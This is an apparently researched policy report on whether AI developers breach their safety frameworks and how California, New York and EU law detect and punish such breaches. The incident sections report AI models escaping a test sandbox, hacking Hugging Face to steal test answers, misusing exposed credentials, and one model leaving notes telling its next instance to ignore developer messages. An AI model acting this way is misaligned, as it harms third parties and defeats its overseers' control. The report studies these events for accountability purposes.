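PauseAI had a stronger case under Commitment VIII, which requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing their models. Google could have met it by stating that no government took part, but it did not answer direct questions from *Fortune* about whether the UK's AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had been involved. PauseAI also found no answer in the technical reports that Google published up to June. Google might reply that the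 clause sets no deadline and does not require a separate answer for each model. But it told *Fortune* that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", according to *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*, a digest of Nolan's article.

The complaint was therefore that Google had missed a procedural duty under the Seoul pledges, not under Google DeepMind's own framework. Even if the lawmakers were right, Google had broken a public promise without breaching its framework.

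The lawmakers wanted Google DeepMind to clarify its commitments on deployment and government testing and to give a timeline for future safety reports, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025). They made these requests in an open letter, which uses no state power, and the British government does not appear to have taken the matter further. Officials would have known whether their own institute had tested the model, so only the public lacked the answer when Google stayed silent.

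### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, states that it had passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking tests. OpenAI could not rule out that the model belonged at High, so it applied the label as a precaution.

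Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that The Midas Project alleged OpenAI had then left out a safeguard that the label required. The dispute concerns a table in the Preparedness Framework. For each level, one column describes the risk and another lists the safeguards. The safeguards for High in cybersecurity include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". According to the risk column, a model able to get around OpenAI's own controls could leave the company unable to track any other risk. This danger is described as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing them.

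OpenAI argued that the words "in conjunction with" limit the safeguard to models that have both hacking skill and long-range autonomy. This reading has some support. Cybersecurity is the only category whose High level calls for protection against misalignment, and the passage about autonomy helps explain why. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in models that are already High or Critical. If the danger arises only when a model has both abilities, it would make sense to require the safeguard only then.

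But the plain wording favours the Midas Project. OpenAI wrote conditions into other parts of the safeguards column, but none about autonomy. In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, the online analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had read the rule as requiring the safeguard for High cybersecurity ability alone, although it added "probably". OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and could give this impression, and promised to clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI could also have clarified the rule before releasing the model, as the Midas Project argued.

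OpenAI's reading helps the company only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI told Nolan that proxy tests and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such ability. However, it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and the evidence in the system card is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. Irregular, a security company, found that the model could not solve any of a set of realistic multi-stage attack challenges.

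When the evidence is inconclusive, the answer depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule the ability out, but it did without the safeguard for autonomy because it lacked firm evidence of that ability. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, the model would have needed the safeguard on either reading.

OpenAI acknowledged that its version of the safeguard, monitoring its staff's use of the model after the fact, would not be good enough for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. Gallagher contrasts that admission with the card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that the High label was "activating the associated safeguards". Someone who read only the introduction would have got the wrong idea. But OpenAI disclosed the gap in the same document, so it is difficult to show that the company misstated its compliance.

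By then SB 53, which required large developers to follow their published frameworks, had been in force for a month, so the Midas Project was also accusing OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. It might have given the same answer either way. Non-compliance is still only suspected, and the two sides largely agree on what OpenAI did but disagree about what it had promised.

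### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a way out through a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July. It later added that the models had also used publicly exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services during the incident.

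OpenAI had run the test without its product safeguards in order to measure the models' full ability. One of the models was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unnamed research model of similar size, which the company has since deactivated. OpenAI's first account credited its own security team with discovering the activity, but Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack when the two companies made contact. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know of the hack until a week after it happened.

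Critics accused OpenAI of ignoring its own Critical level, at which it had promised to halt development. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said he thought that on a plain reading the models had reached that level. They had worked alone over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnston thought OpenAI could dispute the label by citing the phrase "of all severity levels" and arguing that the models had not shown the most serious kind of exploit, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

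OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level. It promised a review, and on 28 July it added that its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee would consider the findings under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but did not mention the research model by name or description. In September, OpenAI designated a later model as Critical and called it the first, which implies that the research model never received that label.

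Even if the research model was Critical, OpenAI may not have broken its promise. The company shut the model down after the attack, so any failure to halt development would have come earlier, when it may not have known what the model could do. But the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months beforehand, according to CyberScoop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

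The accusation about misalignment safeguards is stronger. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.6 as High. In February, it had excused itself from the safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex because, it said, that model lacked long-range autonomy. The models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked by themselves for days, so that reason no longer seems to apply. "So where are the safeguards now," Johnston asked. OpenAI could still argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", which its framework does not define.

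OpenAI's later statements suggest that it had useful safeguards and did not apply them to the test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and large training runs, and had not covered all the runs in which models used tools. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the guardrails in OpenAI's products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company presumably wanted to reassure its customers, but this also means that the attack might have been avoidable.

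METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis on the same day as the technical report. OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). They concentrated on how the agents worked together rather than on whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

State officials later investigated and sued OpenAI, but the attack on Hugging Face gave them grounds to act whether or not there had been a breach. The attack hurt another company but may not have been a breach, whereas Anthropic's lapses in 2024 were breaches that hurt nobody.

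### Astra and the pauses at OpenAI

Within a month of the attack, OpenAI had to apply its Critical level to Astra, a different model that was not involved.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | What it paused or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models; kept its largest planned run on hold |
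| 28 August | No new finding | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are good enough for release | Kept some smaller experimental runs on hold |
| 3 September | No new finding | Released Astra as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that fell short of its new requirements. On 18 August, a significant number of the model's training and testing jobs were still on hold, but others were running. Headlines such as ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* wrongly suggested that OpenAI had carried out the halt that its framework requires at the Critical level.

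If OpenAI's duty began when it found that the model had reached the threshold, there was no breach, because safeguards were ready by then. OpenAI had stricter requirements in place by 1 September, and *Path to Astra* (2026) states the company's judgement that they were sufficient.

If the duty began when Astra acquired the ability, OpenAI's position is weaker. The model was probably Critical before the announcement, by 7 August or earlier, and OpenAI went on developing parts of it while working out what protections it needed. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the halt applies only until it has specified its standards for Critical, and that it did this by setting stricter requirements as soon as it became concerned.

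In February, a finding of "cannot rule out" was enough for OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High. In August, the same finding about Astra and the more dangerous Critical level led only to a partial pause. OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra from then on and required monitoring whenever the model used tools, but it did not fully treat the model as Critical until it was ready to release it.

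The evidence for the designation also shows how open to interpretation the definition is. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI summarised the Critical level as the ability to do this across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The formal definition, quoted in the same post, requires exploits of all severity levels and no human intervention. The summary sets a looser standard, which the research model that led the Hugging Face attack might also have met.

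OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company was still preparing the new version. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework by then, so failing to do so was not a breach, but it meant that the company had to decide what Critical required while it already had a model that might be at that level.

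*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pauses were the first of their kind at OpenAI. It is unclear whether the framework caused them. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it later described the two-week pause as a response to the attack, meant to harden its training systems. Astra's possible Critical rating was only one of its reasons for slowing down. OpenAI promised to work with government agencies on testing Astra, but it presented the pauses as its own decision and did not mention any government order.

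### Who decides whether there was a breach

In all five cases, the company itself decided what happened next. Anthropic found its own breaches and declared them harmless. Google denied that it had broken a commitment. OpenAI denied one allegation, did not answer the central question in another, and decided for itself when Astra became Critical and when its safeguards were adequate. Outsiders could object, but Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a company releases a model.

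At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the company's safety framework covers a model. Employees can report suspected violations, and the company promises to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional" action. However, nothing requires it to publish the result or let an outsider check it.

Even a precise limit can leave room for dispute over whether a company has breached it. According to Gallagher, xAI set its 50% limit on lying in August 2025 and a week later released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the same test. This is the closest case to an undisputed failure to meet a threshold, because anyone can compare the two numbers. But xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, so it had kept its discretion over which models the limit covered.

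Google took a similar position in February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations still applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, and that Google had also run further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested to Gallagher that the updated Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model. Google may well have done the work it promised, but outsiders could not tell from what it had published.

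Whether the first premise holds, that a breach occurs, depends on how serious the breach must be. Small procedural breaches are almost certain. Anthropic found several in its framework's first year, and other companies would probably find some too if they looked as hard. There is much less evidence of serious breaches, in which a company goes ahead with a dangerous model without a safeguard it promised. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and the Hugging Face incident give good grounds for suspicion, but OpenAI has not admitted a breach in either, and its framework is loose enough to give it a defence.

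The admitted breaches are also a poor guide to how often serious ones happen, since admitting to a missing safeguard might harm a company far more than admitting to a late test. In remarks that Gallagher quotes, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the company to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, because finding otherwise could have forced it to slow down while its competitors kept going. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but the pressure he described increases as companies make stricter commitments.

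## How a government would learn of a breach

Once a company has released a model, customers and researchers can test it and compare the results with the company's promises. They can't do this with a model that the company uses only internally. The company's own staff then hold nearly all the evidence, and the government may not learn of a breach unless the company reports it, an employee speaks up or the model harms someone outside the company.

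### What companies must report in California

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with disasters. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
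- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

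The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 does not include a breach of a safety framework in its list of incidents that companies must report. Suppose a company runs a dangerous model internally for a month without the monitoring it promised, and nothing goes wrong. The company has broken its framework, and therefore SB 53, but it has no incident to report.

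Two other duties might reveal such a breach. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of what they did to meet their framework. Developers write both documents themselves. SB 53 forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

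An incident report may also fail to reach the official who could act on it. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for SB 53's civil penalties, and the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to other state agencies but is not required to. The public will learn even less, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office must publish anonymized annual summaries, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

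KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack, because California's law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The statute's text only partly supports this. The attack is not known to have hurt anyone, which rules out most of the list. But a model deceiving its developer can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, and the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit that deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. The escape was therefore arguably reportable, if breaking out through an unknown flaw amounts to deceiving the developer and if the escape showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Both points are doubtful, so OpenAI probably had no duty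 to report. The case for a duty would be much stronger if a model falsified its logs to hide an escape.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the attack, according to KQED. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It proposed that developers be required to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would help a company notice a similar attack, but the state might still not learn of it unless the reporting duty also covered such attacks.

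### Reporting duties in Europe and New York

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to SB 53 than to the EU rules.

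| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
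| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines, or has facts enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred | When the company becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Information on internal use | Risk summaries every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Risk summaries every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Records of evaluations and key risk decisions, on request |

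The Code covers far more incidents than SB 53. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, treats a cyberattack as reportable even if nobody is hurt. A company must report when it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. Under these terms, OpenAI would have had five days to report the Hugging Face attack after connecting its models to the attack. A company must later explain the root cause and describe any related pattern it has found, which can include near misses. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in police reports, news coverage and social media, which helps when outsiders notice a problem first.

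It is less clear whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so experts doubt that it applies to the summer's incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. But the same article cites a Euronews report that a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the European market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One of the models in that attack was already public, so the Act might be harder to apply to an attack by unreleased models alone.

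It is also not entirely clear from the Act how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The article says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office already knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, so officials didn't need a formal report to find out.

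New York's law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Its main advantages over California's law are faster reporting and a better route for reports to reach the people who can sue. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, notes that the New York office that receives the reports must consider passing them to the state's attorney general.

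### What the company itself notices

A duty to report only helps if the company knows something has happened. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which its models misbehave, along with six examples. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its working notes, including one for its next instance to ignore the developer's messages. This happened on 18 July, and OpenAI discovered it on 9 August, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*. In another, a model searched for other people's exposed access keys and used them without permission. OpenAI discovered that case after ten days and published it nearly four months later.

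After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had got into other organizations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx. It might not have found them if a rival's accident hadn't prompted the search. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that models had escaped containment, and that this did not prove other developers had avoided it.

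OpenAI's disclosure scheme should make more cases public, since the company admitted that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc". Any employee can now flag a case, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The scheme covers what models do, so a failure to install a promised safeguard would fall outside it unless a model misbehaved as a result.

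Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to a November 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. A competitor might therefore learn of a danger before any government does. The review found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at any of these companies or at xAI. Chinese rules require AI providers to report unlawful content and misuse to the authorities, but the rules mainly cover what the public can read and see.

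### Employees who speak up

SB 53 protects some employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with the right authority inside the company that their employer has violated the law's rules for developers. Those rules require a company to follow its own framework, so an employee can report a breach that has hurt nobody and that the company itself would not have to report.

An employee who reports a violation needs only reasonable cause to believe that it occurred. If the company retaliates and the employee sues, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Officers and directors see the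 reports every quarter, except any that accuse them.

SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices that monitoring is switched off might not qualify, although SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for other employees. The special protections also don't cover someone who goes to a journalist.

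Employees with whistleblower protections are well placed to know about a breach, but they may be the people who decided that a safeguard was good enough, and they are unlikely to report their own judgement as a violation. Vague frameworks further discourage reporting, because an employee who suspects a breach has to risk their career on one interpretation of disputed wording.

In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter considered the existing protections too limited. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute text, they asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel that allows anonymous reports.

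### Outside evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators can test a model before its public release, but the company usually decides what they examine. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to examining one week of the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could say publicly about its risk report. Government testers have more freedom to tell other officials what they find, but testing a model's hacking skill does not show them whether the company monitors how its own staff use the model.

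In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Evaluators working inside a company could watch how staff use an unreleased model from day to day, which they could not do if they only had access to a finished model for two weeks. But if the terms require evaluators to get the company's permission before speaking to officials, they might discover a breach and be unable to report it.

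Auditors check whether a company followed its procedures, usually some time afterwards. They can find a missing approval or a test that nobody ran, but may miss a safeguard that was off for a week between audits. Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside review of its procedures about once a year, and in 2026 Illinois passed the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). In September, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws also asked the companies to agree on a pace of development that third parties would verify, because the legislators expected the technology to move faster than governments could.

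### Victims, researchers and journalists

A victim may notice an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July. Victims have a strong reason to investigate and no reason to protect the developer. But they may not know whose model attacked them, and they can't see what safeguards the developer had promised to use.

Outside researchers uncovered another case without a victim reporting it. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) describes how four of them studied DseWiki, a German website for programmers that AI agents had turned into a noticeboard. Between 11 May and 2 July, 3,103 agents made 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages, leaving each other results, links and answers. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI systems, which made the researchers' job easier than it might be next time.

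Reuters first reported the incident, drawing on the researchers' report and people briefed on the matter, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. A few days later, on 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. Its spokesman would not say when the report arrived, so it isn't clear whether the Commission heard first from OpenAI or from the press.

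Both cases became known because the agents left traces on other people's computers, and they may be a small share of all such incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". A company that merely used a dangerous model without the promised protection would leave no such traces, and journalists would probably need a source inside the company to learn of it.

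### Why a company might hide a breach

A company that discovers its own breach has to decide whether to disclose it. Suppose, for illustration, that disclosure would do the company 10 units of harm through bad publicity, delays and legal trouble. Concealment would do it 50 units of harm if anyone found out, but there is only a 15% chance of that. The expected harm from concealment is 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 units, so a company that cared only about minimizing harm to itself would keep quiet.

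Any of three changes would make disclosure cheaper.

| Change | Cost of disclosure | Expected cost of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 |
| Being caught concealing costs 80 | 10 | 0.15 × 80 = 12 |
| Leniency halves the cost of disclosure | 5 | 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 |
| The chance of being found out rises to 25% | 10 | 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 |

With the other numbers unchanged, disclosure has the lower expected loss once the loss from being caught passes about 67, the loss from disclosing falls below 7.5, or the chance of being found out passes 20%. Whistleblowers alone could push that chance past 20%. If twelve employees know about a breach and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%.

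Real companies can't calculate these odds so precisely, and some executives would disclose a breach because they thought it was right. But disclosure is fairly certain to hurt a company immediately, while concealment may never hurt it, so hiding a breach is probably more tempting than the calculation implies.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), some of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind, identifies similar obstacles. Companies fear that reporting will reveal trade secrets, damage their reputations and lead to lawsuits, and they don't want to expose themselves while their competitors stay silent. The paper proposes that companies give commercially sensitive details only to governments, while competitors and independent experts get information about risks, with the company's name removed where necessary. Companies could also pay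 a deposit when they join the reporting scheme and get it back over time for reporting in good faith. Governments could protect companies from liability arising from what they report, and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting.

The paper does not test these proposals on AI companies. SB 53 contains some of the same ideas. It keeps incident reports confidential, which makes disclosure less risky for companies, and it penalizes a failure to report. But the maximum penalty for not reporting is $1 million, the same as for breaking the framework, and the statute does not reduce the penalty for a company that reports itself. Under the Code in Europe, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is reassuring but does not guarantee leniency.

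Kolt and colleagues also warn that requiring companies to disclose test results may discourage them from testing rigorously. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, so a company that looks less carefully will have less to report. A government that punishes only concealment could therefore discourage companies from looking for problems, unless it also requires them to monitor and test.

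Leniency can also make breaches more attractive. In the original example, a company that broke its framework and kept quiet expected to lose 7.5. If leniency means that a company that reports its breach loses only 5, a company that stood to gain 6 by skipping a safeguard would no longer be deterred. Raising the penalty for concealment or the chance of detection makes breaches less attractive, because the company then expects to lose at least 10 whether it reports the breach or conceals it.

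Regulators that want people to report their own violations usually offer leniency only for honest mistakes. In the United States, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but crimes and accidents are not protected. An AI regulator could similarly reduce the penalty for a company that omitted a safeguard by mistake, reported it quickly and fixed it, while keeping the full penalty for one that left the safeguard out to save time.

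The comparison with aviation has limits. A report with the name removed reveals little about which of many thousands of pilots wrote it, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a competitor could often guess which one was involved. Aviation regulators can also, as Kolt and colleagues point out, carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology instead of relying on confessions, so a manufacturer has good reason to expect them to find what it fails to report.

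## Laws that make a company's own framework enforceable

A government that learns of a breach needs a law that lets it respond. Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, no American law made it illegal in itself for a company to break its safety framework. Officials who wanted to act had to find another law that applied, such as a ban on deceiving customers. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that require the largest AI developers to follow their own frameworks, and the European Union has related rules.

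### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Legislators usually regulate a dangerous product by setting a safety standard and punishing companies that don't meet it. California tried this in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and its successor, SB 53, lets companies set their own standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes the July 2025 draft, says the bill did not prescribe any particular standards for companies' safety plans.

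The main duty in the final text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) is for a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The July draft did not include the words "comply with". A later clause of the final text makes failure to comply with the framework punishable by a civil penalty, a fine that a court imposes without convicting anyone of a crime.

If a company left its promised monitoring off for a month, the attorney general would have to prove that the framework contained the promise, that the promise applied to the model, and that the company broke it. The attorney general would not have to prove that anyone was hurt, although the size of the fine depends on how severe the violation was.

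SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements about compliance but not the failure to comply. If a court decided that OpenAI's critics were right about GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's honest belief in its own reading of its framework might excuse what it said about its safeguards but, on the wording of the statute, not the missing safeguard. SB 53 doesn't specify whose reading should prevail when a framework is ambiguous.

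### How a company can lawfully lower its standard

SB 53 lets large developers change their frameworks at any time without anyone's permission, so a company that expects to break a promise can delete it first. If a change is material, the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

Because a company has 30 days to publish a changed framework, the published version can differ from the one it is following. Suppose a company deletes its promise of monitoring on 1 March, starts using the model without monitoring on 5 March, and publishes the new framework on 31 March. Until then, the public would be reading a promise that the company no longer considers binding. The attorney general could argue that the published version remained in force until the company replaced it, because the law requires companies to publish the framework they comply with. The company could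 reply that the law expressly allows it to publish afterwards. It could avoid the argument by publishing on 1 March, as Anthropic's own policy would require.

Amending a framework does not excuse earlier breaches. The company's justification for the amendment also has to be honest, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. If a company claimed that new research had made monitoring unnecessary when its actual reason was to save money, the claim could be a violation.

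SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside testing and the risks of internal use. It also defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a general statement of good intentions would probably not qualify. But a company could cover all ten subjects with modest promises, and each further promise would give it another way to break the law. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their legally required frameworks thin, as critics say Anthropic did with the separate one it wrote for SB 53.

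### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. Only "large" developers, whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have to write and follow a framework. A company that raised billions from investors but had almost no sales could therefore train a very powerful model without having to publish a framework, though it would still have to report serious incidents.

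Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The law does not authorize anyone to order a company to withdraw a model or stop developing one. The only injunctions it mentions are those that protect employees who report violations. It leaves other laws in place, so the attorney general can ask a court for broader orders under general state law, as California did when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

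Late amendments to the California law cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The federal government could therefore weaken the law for a particular company without new legislation, if the company agreed to contract terms that conflict with it.

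### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, including its thresholds for computing power and revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A court might give some weight to this difference if a company's framework were very vague.

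The maximum penalty in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster notes that the limits were $10 million and $30 million before the state amended the law in 2026. As in California, the attorney general has to sue to obtain a penalty.

New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the scheme's running costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers matters such as the company's addresses, owners and contact details, not the safety of its models. The law does not require officials to refuse a statement because a company has broken its framework. If a company fails to file, the new office in the Department of Financial Services can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing.

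Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that the new office can also make rules. The statute lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements, which could include making companies send it their frameworks. New York could therefore learn more about companies' promises without passing another law, but this power doesn't let the office decide what companies must promise in their frameworks.

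Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a rule on disclosure statements that starts on 1 January 2027, and it requires companies to publish and follow a framework from 1 January 2028. The penalties are the same as New York's, and again only the attorney general can sue to enforce the framework.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the New York and Illinois laws expressly bar people harmed by a breach from suing a developer under them, but California's SB 53 does not. That leaves slightly more room for a private claim in California, although only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

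### The EU AI Act and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, even if their own frameworks don't commit them to it. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, regardless of its revenue or where it is based.

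The Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, implement it, keep it up to date and give the AI Office access to it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies.

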